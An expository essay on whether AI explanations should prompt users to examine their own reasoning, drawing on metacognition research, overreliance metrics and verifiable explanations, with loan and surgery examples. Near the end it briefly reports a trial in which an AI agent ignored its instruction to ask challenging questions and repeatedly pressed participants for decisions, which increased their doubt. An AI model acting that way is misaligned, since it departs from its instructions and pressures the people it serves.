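# Should AI explanations prompt users to reflect on their own reasoning?

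## What metacognition is and how judgement of AI is measured

Explainable AI refers to methods and interfaces that show people why an AI system produced an output. Most of them describe the system, such as which inputs mattered or which steps led to the answer. Metacognition, a term from psychology, means monitoring and steering one's own thinking. It matters when a person decides how to use an AI's answer, because a sensible decision depends on both how good the answer is and how good the person's own judgement would be without it. Some researchers therefore want explanations to make people examine their own reasoning as well as the machine's. Others would focus on making the AI's answer easier to check.

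A loan officer has read an application and leans towards approving it. The bank's software estimates a 55 per cent risk of default and recommends refusal. The main reasons it lists are a negative item on the applicant's credit report and his self-employment. These look sensible, but she had already seen the credit report and thought the item minor. She now has to decide whether to change her mind. The screen explains the software's estimate but gives her no information about her own judgement. For example, it doesn't show how often she has been right about self-employed applicants with one old negative item on their credit reports, and she may never have considered this herself.

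### Monitoring and control

The standard model of the officer's thinking comes from research on memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into an object level and a meta-level. At the object level, a person does the work of reading the file, comparing income with repayments and reaching a verdict. The meta-level holds a model of that work. Monitoring sends information up to the meta-level, which keeps the model current, and produces a confidence judgement. Control sends information down to start, continue or stop some piece of thinking. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control by itself yields no information about how the work is going, so a person needs monitoring to guide it.

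Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, applied the model to reasoning and problem solving, comparing it to a thermostat that registers the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. In the same way, a confident officer signs, while an unsure one reopens the file, rings the applicant or goes along with the software. The loop can fail like a thermostat with a bad thermometer, which still runs the furnace but at the wrong times.

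One experiment that Nelson and Narens report suggests that people can badly misjudge how well they have learned something. College students were told to study each item on a list until they were sure they would recall everything on a test. They stopped when they felt ready, then recalled 49 per cent. They had only one study period per item, and Nelson and Narens leave open how much motivation affected the result. Reasoning shows a similar pattern. In the two-response procedure, people give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then have time to reconsider. Ackerman and Thompson report that people who feel strongly that they are right spend little time reconsidering and rarely change their answer, and that the feeling can be strong even when the answer is wrong. They also report that people often keep their first answer after reconsidering, so a correct final answer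 was usually correct from the start. This gives reason to doubt that extra time alone will correct a bad judgement.

The feeling can mislead because people have no direct view of their own accuracy and infer it from cues. Ackerman, in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, sums up the field's premise as "monitoring drives control", so the quality of the cues matters a great deal. Fluency, the ease with which an answer arrives, is the cue with the most evidence behind it. In one experiment that Ackerman and Thompson describe, people saw a problem followed by a proposed solution and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted solutions that appeared after 50 milliseconds more often than those that appeared after 150 or 300, whether or not the solutions were right. Familiarity has a similar effect. People are more confident when they reason about familiar material, even though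 their existing beliefs about it can make their logic worse.

Surprise is a more useful cue, at least sometimes. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, describes feelings that arise during a task and signal unexpected difficulty, an error, or unexpected progress. The loan officer who expected an approval and reads "refuse" feels this kind of surprise, and may recheck the file. She feels no such surprise when the software's recommendation matches her expectation, even if both are wrong.

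The cues people use to judge difficulty can be accurate or misleading. People feel less sure about problems that bring two conflicting answers to mind, and those problems are in fact harder. But people judge an anagram that can pass for a word, such as HIWEN, to be easier than HNWEI, when it is actually harder to solve. Proust also separates monitoring based on feelings like these from monitoring based on beliefs about oneself ("I am good with small-business files"). A reflection prompt, meaning a question or instruction that asks users to examine their own reasoning, assumptions or confidence, addresses the beliefs more readily than the feelings. People often feel certain without knowing why, so a question such as "why are you confident?" may draw out a reason that had little to do with their certainty.

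### Calibration and resolution

A person's confidence judgements can be good in two ways, and one is possible without the other. Calibration is how closely their average confidence matches their average success. Resolution, which some papers call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well their confidence separates the cases they get right from those they get wrong.

Suppose three officers each decide ten applications and get seven right. After each decision, they state how likely they think they are to be correct.

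| Officer | Confidence in the 7 right decisions | Confidence in the 3 wrong decisions | Average confidence | Gap from actual success (70%) | Difference between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Beth | 85% | 35% | 70% | 0 | 50 points |
| Carla | 95% | 75% | 89% | +19 points | 20 points |

Anna is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. She knows that about three of her ten decisions are wrong but not which ones, so if she has time to recheck three, she can only pick them at random. Beth is equally well calibrated, and she can tell which three to recheck. Carla is far too confident, but her confidence still separates her correct decisions from her mistakes, so if she rechecks every decision she feels less than 90 per cent sure of, she finds every mistake.

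Good calibration helps a person judge roughly how much help she needs from an AI overall, while good resolution helps her judge where she needs it. An intervention can improve calibration without improving resolution. According to Ackerman and Thompson, when researchers trained university students to solve difficult syllogisms, the training reduced the students' overconfidence but did not improve their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Similarly, an interface that lowered every user's confidence from 90 per cent to 70 could look like a success on a chart of average confidence without giving anyone a better idea of which answers to doubt.

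People differ on these measures too. Those who do badly at a task tend to overestimate their performance, and those who do well tend to underestimate it. People who are overconfident on one reasoning task also tend to be overconfident on others, whereas resolution is less consistent across measures. Ackerman and Thompson write that confident people act on their decisions whether or not the decisions are correct, so overconfident people act when they should not and underconfident people fail to act when they are right.

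### Kinds of explanation

The list of reasons on the loan officer's screen is a feature-based explanation, which shows how much each input counted. It is also local, because it covers a single prediction. A global explanation covers the whole model, for instance by ranking the inputs by their influence across all the bank's applications. The officer could use a global explanation to learn that credit history usually counts most, and a local one to check whether it did for this applicant.

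Local explanations often use Shapley values, which divide the difference between the model's average prediction and the prediction at hand among the inputs and always add up to exactly that difference. If the average applicant has a predicted default risk of 30 per cent and this one has 55, the 25-point difference might consist of 20 points for the negative item on the credit report, 8 for self-employment and minus 3 for education. But a single figure per input hides interactions between inputs. Self-employment might raise the risk only for applicants who also have a bad credit record. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) used a setting close to the officer's in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. They asked participants to act as private lenders, showed them 16 loan requests with predicted default risks, and shaded each applicant's details according to their Shapley values. The predictions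 came from a model that combined 100 decision trees, which a person could read individually but not follow all at once.

Language models introduced a different form of explanation, the reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text shown before or beside the answer. A trace reads like a colleague's working. Unlike Shapley values, however, its steps don't have to add up to the output, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether they determined the answer. Traces are also fluent by design. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn that language models present fabrications in the same confident prose as facts, and that users can mistake polish for reliability. This worry is reasonable, given how much human confidence already depends on fluency.

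### The illusion of explanatory depth

All these explanations are meant to help people understand, but people are poor judges of how much they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil in 2002. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal account, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimation of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such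 as cooking pasta, so it is not just a general tendency to overrate oneself.

Why ratings fall is less settled than the fall itself. It may not come only from people finding gaps in their knowledge of the thing they tried to explain, because their ratings for other things fall too. In the first experiment in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Ratings dropped for the explained device and for the others. Since people often give lower ratings the second time anyway, two further experiments added a comparison group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. The effect held, and people who had tried to explain how a zipper works reported knowing less about how snow forms.

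Failing to explain a zipper teaches a person nothing about snow, so part of the exercise's effect is to make people more modest in general. This is closer to lowering everyone's average confidence than to showing people where their knowledge is thin. (The parallel with calibration and resolution is loose, because ratings of understanding are not the same as confidence in being right.) The wording of the question may also explain some of the effect. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "how does this work?" can mean "how do I operate it?", and that people may answer the easier question. If so, part of the drop occurs because people are answering a different question in the second rating. Rozenblit and Keil's training on the scale should have limited this problem but may not have removed it.

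Chromik and colleagues found that the illusion extends to AI explanations, at least for people without technical training. They observed 40 participants under supervision and then ran the study with 107 online workers. Participants felt they understood the lending model less well after the researchers tested them on it. A lender who has seen what counted for a few applicants can easily believe that she knows how the model treats every applicant. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also overestimate their understanding because they feel they already know whatever a search engine or an AI could readily tell them.

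### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Understanding matters to the bank only if it helps the officer take the software's advice when it is right and refuse it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measure these behaviours, and describes appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly.

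The table below illustrates the measures using the example of an imaginary officer who reviews 100 applications. For each one, she makes a first decision alone, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision.

| Her first decision | AI advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong | How the wrong ones count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 | – |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 | Underreliance |
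| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 | Overreliance on the older count; excluded from the newer one |
| **Total** | | **100** | **76** | **24** | |

Alone, the officer is right 70 times and the AI 80 times. With the AI's advice, she is right 76 times, so the advice helped her, but she still did worse than the AI alone.

The older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, uses only the advice and the final decision. The AI was wrong 20 times and she ended up with its wrong answer in 16 of them, an overreliance rate of 80 per cent. It was right 80 times and she went against it in 8, an underreliance rate of 10 per cent. But in the ten cases in the bottom row, she had made the same mistake before she saw any advice, so it seems odd to say that she relied on the AI for it.

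A newer count, the appropriateness view, uses only the cases where either her first decision or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is the share of her own mistakes that she corrected when the AI was right, which was 12 of 20, or 60 per cent. Relative self-reliance is the share of her right answers that she kept when the AI was wrong, which was 4 of 10, or 40 per cent. The review found ten studies using the older count, ten using the newer one, and two using a third scheme, which sorts outcomes by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Comparisons between studies therefore need care, because the same officer can have an overreliance rate of 80 per cent in one paper and a rate of 60 per cent in another, based on her six bad switches out of ten.

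Cruder measures are even more misleading. The officer's final decision matches the advice in 88 of 100 cases, and she changes her mind in 18, but neither figure measures whether she agreed or switched in the right cases.

The overreliance rate is also an incomplete measure. A colleague who accepted every recommendation would have an overreliance rate of 100 per cent, the worst possible, yet she would get 80 decisions right, four more than the officer who tried to judge for herself. Someone who sided with the AI in the 20 cases where only it was right, and with herself in the 10 where only she was right, would get 90. In this example, then, better judgement about whom to follow can add at most ten correct decisions in a hundred compared with blind acceptance. The officer needs resolution to gain any of those ten. If her confidence were as flat as Anna's, her best policy would be to follow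 the software every time. Choosing whom to follow cannot correct the ten shared mistakes, because both answers are the same and someone has to notice that they are wrong.

Two features of the research limit how far such figures apply to a real loan officer. Twenty of the 22 studies made participants decide before they saw the advice, because the newer count needs a first decision, but at work the recommendation is often already on the screen. Deciding first may itself change how people think. This is the idea behind cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they can proceed. Twenty of the studies also relied on lay participants or online workers, and newcomers to a task have very little track record to know about compared with an officer who has years of lending experience.

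### Whether the answer is right, and who should decide

The table counts 12 cases in which the officer usefully switched, but it doesn't show why she did. She may have looked at the file again and seen that the AI's answer was correct. Or she may have deferred without checking anything, because she thought the software was generally better than she is with self-employed applicants. These reasons rest on different judgements. Judging whether the AI's answer is right requires evidence about the case, while judging whether she or the AI is better placed to decide requires a fair idea of how well each of them does on cases of this kind.

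The tasks used in studies make it easy to merge people's judgement of the AI with their judgement of themselves. If the only options are to approve or refuse, and the officer and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, so her estimate that the AI is right is also her estimate that she is wrong. The two judgements are distinct when she has to delegate a case to the AI before seeing its answer, because she has only her view of the AI and of herself to go on. They are also distinct when the AI gives advice, since she may believe that the software is more accurate than she is overall and still notice that it has misread a date on this form. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on models of reliance that separate how correct people think the AI is, how correct they think they are, and what they stand to gain or lose. They also broaden overreliance to include delegating decisions that a person should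 have kept, which counting accepted and rejected advice does not detect.

A feature-based explanation gives the officer information mainly about the AI. It might show that the model gave weight to something irrelevant, which is a reason to doubt the answer. But it contains nothing about her own record with such files, so she still lacks half of what she needs to compare herself with the software.

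Researchers have often asked people how much they trust the system instead of measuring these two judgements. People usually give one trust rating for the whole system, so it cannot show whether they believed the right answers more than the wrong ones, and it doesn't cover how they see themselves. Trust ratings also predict behaviour poorly. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may highly trust a system merely because it agrees with her, and that another may distrust a system but have to rely on it. People may also accept advice they think little of because it saves time or reduces their workload.

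Self-reports can still be useful. Nelson and Narens compared introspection to a telescope. An astronomer might assume the telescope gives a true picture, while a specialist in optics also studies its distortions. Researchers can do the same with confidence ratings. If participants rate their confidence in every decision, and the researcher knows which decisions were right, the researcher can measure the distortions as calibration and resolution. Eight of the 22 studies in the review recorded people's confidence in their decisions.

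## The case for explanations that make users examine their own reasoning

Researchers who want explanations to cover the user as well as the machine draw mostly on the psychology of metacognition. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, apply it to systems that produce text, code or images on request. Forshaw, in *The Metacognition Paradox*, argues that such systems take away the conditions under which people normally notice how their thinking is going. Neither paper sets out its case as a list of premises, but together they supply an argument with four:

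1. How much people rely on an AI depends on how confident they are in themselves.
2. That confidence is often wrong, so people rely on AI in the wrong places.
3. Using AI removes the signs of difficulty that would otherwise correct their confidence.
4. The interface is where the correction can happen, because it is in front of people while they decide.

If these claims are true, a list of the software's reasons does not address a major cause of bad reliance. The loan officer's screen should also prompt her to question her own view of the file.

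### Self-confidence and reliance

Some direct evidence links self-confidence to reliance. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues (2022) in which participants' confidence in themselves, but not their confidence in the AI, predicted whether they relied on it. Similarly, in research on memory aids, people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders even after researchers account for how good their memory is, so confidence has an influence separate from ability.

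Most of this evidence comes from studies of AI that recommends a decision or of tools such as reminders. Tankelevitch and colleagues found no comparable work on generative AI that both measured and manipulated people's self-confidence. Without manipulating confidence, researchers can't easily tell whether changing it would change what people do.

Whether people overrate or underrate themselves also matters. He and colleagues, whom Tankelevitch and colleagues also cite, found that people who did badly at logical reasoning tended to overrate themselves and therefore relied on the AI too little. A prompt that made these people doubt themselves would lead them to rely on the AI more often, which would help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The argument therefore depends on prompts improving resolution, because a general loss of confidence would push people towards the AI whether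 or not it was right.

Prompts to reflect also need to address the right kind of confidence. A person can be confident in her ability to do a task, to instruct an AI to do it, or to judge the result. For example, someone who writes poor contracts may still be good at spotting a bad one.

The least controversial premise is that people misjudge themselves, since poor performers often overestimate their results. But people who misjudge themselves don't necessarily rely on AI too much or too little. Some student programmers spent a long time repairing an AI's suggestions before giving up on them, which looks like overreliance, whereas Kazemitabaar and colleagues found no evidence of overreliance among novices learning to program with AI.

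### Missing signs of difficulty

Forshaw lists four conditions that metacognition needs. Something has to prompt it, people need time for it apart from the task, they have to recognise that the situation calls for it, and they have to notice feelings such as confusion or frustration. She argues that a chatbot's usual behaviour works against all four. Someone who drafts a tenancy agreement by hand may reach the clause on deposits and realise they don't know the law. If a chatbot drafts it, they read a clause that sounds right and never get stuck.

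The speed of AI output may add to the problem. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite research in which faster online searches made people more confident that they would remember what they had found, though search speed apparently doesn't affect memory. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that quick, plentiful AI output could similarly raise users' confidence in the output and in their own ability to judge it. Ackerman (2014) found that people settled for less certainty when a problem took longer to solve, so readers may also accept a forty-page report with less certainty than they would require for a paragraph.

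More directly, Forshaw cites Stone and Storm (2021), who found that people who looked things up on the internet became overconfident (worse calibration) and less able to tell what they knew from what the search had given them (worse resolution). She also cites Fernandes and colleagues (2026), whose participants scored 3 points higher on reasoning tasks with ChatGPT but overestimated their performance by 4 points. Both results fit her account, but neither alone shows that a loss of difficulty was the cause. Some of her other evidence is about loss of skill, which people can be well aware of. For instance, clinicians who had used AI-assisted detection over time detected less without it.

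There is also a good deal of evidence that working with AI feels difficult. In the user studies that Tankelevitch and colleagues review, beginners who had to write instructions for a chatbot struggled to get started, and some programmers turned off automatic suggestions because the suggestions interrupted their thinking. When the output is poor, the cause could be an unclear instruction, the wrong settings, a task the system does badly, or bad luck, since the same instruction can produce different results. For these users, the difficulty has moved from producing an answer to asking for it and checking it. Forshaw's premise fits the loan officer better, because the recommendation appears without her asking and looks just as finished when it is wrong.

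### What an interface can correct

People can learn to monitor their thinking better. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite training that gives people feedback on their confidence judgements, as well as question prompts that improved results at work and in education. Unlike a course taken months earlier, an interface can give such help while the user is making a decision.

However, a question such as "how sure are you?" gives the officer no information about whether they are right. Tankelevitch and colleagues point out that people usually need an objective measure of their performance, such as the number of errors they have caught, to adjust their confidence. The bank will eventually have such a measure for the loans it made, because it will learn which borrowers defaulted, but it will never learn whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted. For an email, there may be no agreed measure.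 An interface can help most where it can show people their own record, but a manager could show them that record too.

People may also enjoy reflecting without learning much about the limits of their reflection. *Reflection Before Action* (2025) is about big life decisions, not AI advice. Most of its participants welcomed support while they reflected, but in a questionnaire afterwards they did not explicitly acknowledge that their reflections might have been narrow. Some may have noticed limits that they didn't mention.

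### Two remedies

Tankelevitch and colleagues compare using generative AI to managing a team. A manager has to know what she wants, divide up the work, judge the results and decide which jobs to delegate. They use the term "metacognitive demand" for the monitoring and control that a task requires. Someone who writes an email to a senior colleague will often adopt the right tone without thinking. If she asks an AI to write it, she has to realise that she wants that tone and say so. She then has to judge the draft and, over time, work out whether using the AI for emails is worth the trouble.

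One remedy is to support the user's metacognition. Tankelevitch and colleagues sketch interfaces that help people plan a task, evaluate their own understanding and manage when and how they work. In one mock-up, a coding assistant asks a programmer whether she understands a complicated piece of code. She can answer, put the question off, or change a setting that records how proficient she considers herself.

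The other remedy is to reduce the metacognitive demand on users, partly through simpler settings and partly through explanations. The system could colour the uncertain parts of its answer, or show which words in the instruction led to which parts of the output, so that users can tell whether their wording caused a problem. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe this as moving metacognitive work from the user's mind to the interface.

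The first remedy might be a question on the loan officer's screen about which facts decided her view. The second might be a note that the software's estimates are unreliable for self-employed applicants, which would leave her less to work out for herself. Tankelevitch and colleagues regard the remedies as complementary and concede that they overlap. For example, an explanation of the system that uses unfamiliar terms can make a reader realize that she lacks the expertise to check the answer, even though nobody has asked her to reflect. A separate reflection prompt is therefore harder to justify, because it has to add something to a good account of the system's weak points.

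Tankelevitch and colleagues accept that prompts and explanations can both add mental effort, but expect the balance to improve as people pick up the habits and need fewer reminders. In one study they cite, prompts that gradually faded out produced the largest gains.

### Explaining things to oneself

An older argument comes from the psychology of explanation. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, including the psychologists Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein, argue that people understand a system by explaining it to themselves. They draw on education research, including work by Chi and colleagues (1989) on students who explained worked examples to themselves. People try to make their own sense of whatever material they receive, so the team criticises what it calls the "spoon feeding" approach, in which a designer displays an algorithm's output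 and assumes that the user now understands.

Mueller and colleagues describe a scorecard that ranks the help a system gives to someone trying to explain it. Its eight levels, from lowest to highest, are no explanation, the features the system used, examples of its successes, a general description of its mechanism, its reasoning, examples of its failures, comparisons between cases, and diagnoses of why it failed. The order reflects the complexity of the reasoning each level supports, and the team does not claim that a higher level will always work better.

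The loan officer's list of reasons is on the second level. To move up, the bank could show her self-employed applicants whose risk the software badly misjudged, and let her change details on the form to find out where the software's estimates go wrong.

Even then, she would be explaining the software. She would learn about her own thinking mainly in passing, perhaps when she tried to say why an old negative item on a credit report matters and couldn't. Mueller and colleagues also warn that extra explanatory material may just make people trust a system more, citing the illusion of explanatory depth as a reason. The critiquing systems they describe come closer to prompting self-examination. These systems examine a user's plan and raise objections to it, for instance by comparing its risks with those of alternatives. Mueller and colleagues liken this to a Socratic dialogue because it depends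 on the user's own reasoning.

Mueller and colleagues also argue that people want explanations when something surprises them, so a system shouldn't explain itself all the time. This suggests that a reflection prompt might be most useful at those moments. But a prompt that appears only when the user is surprised won't help when the loan officer and the software make the same mistake. A prompt that also appears when the two agree at least gives her a reason to look again.

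### The reflection machine

Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Questions*, propose a "reflection machine", which asks decision-makers questions about a pending decision, including the machine's recommendation. Haselager and colleagues, including Fischer, had used the term in a 2023 article on medical decision support. Fischer and colleagues want users to weigh information instead of taking it at face value, and to scrutinise both their own assumptions and the system's. They hope this will reduce overreliance and help people take responsibility for their decisions. Much of their evidence comes from medicine without AI, including studies in which reflection improved the accuracy of diagnoses.

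Their contribution is a taxonomy to help designers write the questions. It combines three sources:

- A classification of Socratic questions by Richard Paul supplies the topics, such as purpose, information, assumptions and point of view.
- A bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly have about AI, compiled by Liao and colleagues, links those topics to methods of explanation.
- A revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify kinds of thinking, suggests that questions should make people analyse, evaluate or create. Fischer and colleagues say they draw on it only marginally.

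Liao and colleagues start with a question a user might ask, such as "why this prediction?", and look for a method that answers it. Fischer and colleagues instead turn the answer into a question for the user. Suppose a system recommends back surgery, and Shapley values show that the patient's pain score counted most. An ordinary explanation would be "The system recommends surgery mainly because of the pain score." A designer can turn this into "Does surgery follow from this pain score?" or "Is the pain score the right thing to focus on?"

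The same approach works for a counterfactual explanation, which describes how a different input would have changed the output. "If the patient were fitter, surgery would be more likely to succeed" becomes "Could the patient get fitter before an operation?" To answer, the doctor has to use knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain.

### One patient and ten questions

In an imaginary case, a 48-year-old woman has chronic lower back pain. Her surgeon is leaning towards an operation, and the system recommends one, based mostly on her score on a pain questionnaire and then on her age. Her record lists one previous spinal operation. The table gives a question about this case for each of the taxonomy's ten categories. Several questions adapt examples from Fischer and colleagues, and the last column adds a distinction that the taxonomy doesn't make.

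| Category | Question for the surgeon | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Case information | When was the earlier operation, and on which part of the spine? | The case |
| Relevance of data | Is the pain score the right thing to focus on? | The AI |
| Dataset | How well do the training data represent people who have already had spinal surgery? | The AI |
| Causal structure | How does the need for surgery follow from the pain score and her age? | The AI |
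| Alternatives | What could a combined physical and psychological programme do for her? | The case |
| Assumptions of the decision-maker | You were already leaning towards surgery. What are you taking for granted? | The user's own thinking |
| Stakeholder preferences | How does she feel about a long stay in hospital? | The case |
| Consequences | What would her options be if a second operation failed? | The case |
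| What it would take | What could she change beforehand to make surgery more likely to succeed? | The case |
| Model behaviour | The system's advice changes at age 50. Why should two years matter so much for her? | The AI |

Some questions could fit more than one category in the last column, since a surgeon thinking about the pain score has to think about both the patient and the system. Still, only one of the ten is directly about his own thinking, and it isn't about how confident he is. A reflection machine built from this taxonomy would mostly make him look harder at the case and the recommendation. That may well be useful, but its success would be weak evidence that self-examination helps.

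The question about the surgeon's assumptions is also the hardest to make specific. For most categories, Fischer and colleagues name a source for the questions' content, such as patient data, model documentation or an explanation method. For the decision-maker's assumptions, they list only "general questions". Shapley values show which inputs influenced the system's output, but there is no equivalent method for the surgeon's judgment.

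The surgeon would have to provide his reasoning himself, ideally before seeing the recommendation. Forshaw proposes such a step, in which the AI asks for the user's current view before giving its own. The interface could then ask the surgeon a more specific question: "You gave the scan as your main reason, but the system gave it little weight. What did you see in it?"

Fischer and colleagues recommend open-ended questions because people may treat yes-or-no questions as boxes to tick, though several of their own examples are yes-or-no questions, including "Is the provided data complete?" They advise against using language models to write the questions for now, since the results may be irrelevant or unreliable and a chatbot's conversational manner may encourage overreliance. They also suggest that asking doctors about their expectations can make them more confident, which is an improvement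 only if they are right.

Their paper proposes a design without testing it. It cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations phrased as questions helped people judge whether information was logically valid, but that result doesn't show that the ten categories improve a surgeon's decisions.

### AI that challenges its users

An AI that challenges the user can point out a flaw in her reasoning that she might miss if it only asked her a question. Forshaw cites Sarkar (2024) for the idea of AI that challenges people's thinking instead of completing their tasks. Fischer and colleagues also cite Sarkar, alongside others who want AI to present counterarguments or play devil's advocate. They point to research on human groups in which these roles improved decisions.

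It is hard to choose when the software should challenge the user. If it played devil's advocate against every decision the imaginary loan officer made alone, 70 of every 100 decisions it challenged would be correct. If it challenged her only when its answer differed from hers, it would miss the mistakes they shared, and she would still have to work out which challenges to accept.

Forshaw suggests gentler ways to make people think. An AI could ask for the user's view first, show its assumptions, pause where the work might change direction, point out what is uncertain, and ask people who want help where they are stuck. She presents these as principles that still need testing and warns that users will dismiss prompts that feel like obstacles.

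It may also be hard to get an AI to challenge people. In the randomized trial reported in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an AI agent in a reflection program was instructed to ask gently challenging questions but almost never did. It did follow its instruction to get a decision from participants at each step. The more decisions it demanded, the more doubt participants tended to have at the end, whereas people who answered the same questions in a journal suffered no such harm. The paper attributes this difference to the agent waiting for an answer, following up and asking again. It recommends limiting how many decisions an agent can demand and not letting it praise an option while asking someone to choose.

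## The case for helping users check the AI or weigh the evidence instead

Reflection prompts ask people to make better use of what they already know. Other researchers would rather give them better information, such as an explanation that makes the answer easy to check, evidence for and against several options, or a confidence score that shows which answers to doubt. If one of these works well enough, it may matter much less that people misjudge themselves.

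### Answers that are easy to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only as far as it lets her verify the AI's answer. They judge success by complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The imaginary loan officer fell short of this, getting 76 decisions right with the help of software that got 80 right by itself.

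Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, a person can either believe it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. They compare the route to what computer scientists call a certificate, a proposed solution that is quick to check even when finding one takes very long. For example, colouring the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match may take an enormous amount of searching, but a person can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. Checking the AI's route can only confirm that the maze has a way through, because a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other.

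Even a very poor AI can be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery, who is 80 per cent accurate alone, accepts the correct 10 per cent and gets 80 per cent of the remaining images right herself, for a total of 82 per cent. Blake's accuracy rises from 50 per cent to 55. Neither needs to know how good they are at the task.

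Most explanations don't let users verify the AI's answer, and the format doesn't determine which ones do. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can confirm the answer from the highlight. If the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening praise for the special effects, the user still has to read to the end, where the reviewer calls the film terrible. The loan officer's list of reasons is more like the highlight in the film review. She can see that the credit report counted most, but not whether the applicant will repay.

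Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier experiments. They judge that only five of the explanations allowed people to verify the answer, and all five led to complementary performance. Of the other 24 explanations, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but so did showing people only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, and five successes are few.

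They also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation need not describe how the AI really reached its answer. For example, a route through a maze can be correct however the AI found it. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), puts more weight on describing the model accurately, because a readable but inaccurate explanation may give people unjustified confidence or hide the model's faults. The two views are compatible if people can check the answer itself. When they can't, they have to judge the model by its explanation, and an inaccurate one may mislead them.

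### When people bother to check

An explanation that people can check only helps if they check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat this as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. People can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort but is sometimes a mistake, or they can do the task alone or check the AI. The researchers suspect that explanations failed in many earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as the task. In one experiment, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photo. The explanation listed the ingredients, so checking the AI's answer meant estimating the content of each ingredient and adding up the results.

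Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI was right about 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

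On small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. On large ones (50 by 50) it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also made people more accurate. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, presumably because they are hard to follow across a maze. Errors were easiest to spot when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Larger bonuses for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

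In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or accept fewer credits to see an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. So participants valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

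Mazes suit this theory unusually well because they have one right answer and anyone can see whether a route runs into a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues also deliberately made the explanations perfect, and warn that methods such as Shapley values don't necessarily show whether a prediction is correct.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a more realistic task. Non-experts judged claims with the help of an AI fact-checker, and could easily open the evidence behind its verdict. They relied on the evidence in every condition, and even tried to infer how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had removed the sources' names. When the AI gave a written explanation, people used the evidence less often, but they still relied on it if the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People clearly do use evidence when it is easy to open.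 But their decision to look partly depended on how good the explanation seemed, so they may not check a wrong explanation that seems good.

### What reflection could add to checking

This work suggests an objection to reflection prompts, which is that thinking harder gives people no new information about whether the AI is right. Someone looking at a large maze learns nothing about the route by asking herself how sure she is. On the cost-benefit account, a prompt might make accepting the AI's answer more of a nuisance, but it wouldn't make the answer easier to check.

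Defenders of reflection can reply that people don't always use the information they have. A question may lead the loan officer to remember that the negative item on the credit report came from a dispute over a phone bill, a detail missing from the software's data. She can then consider it in her decision, even though the prompt gave her no new information. This reply works only when the user knows something relevant, so it is more convincing for an experienced officer than for an online worker who is new to the task.

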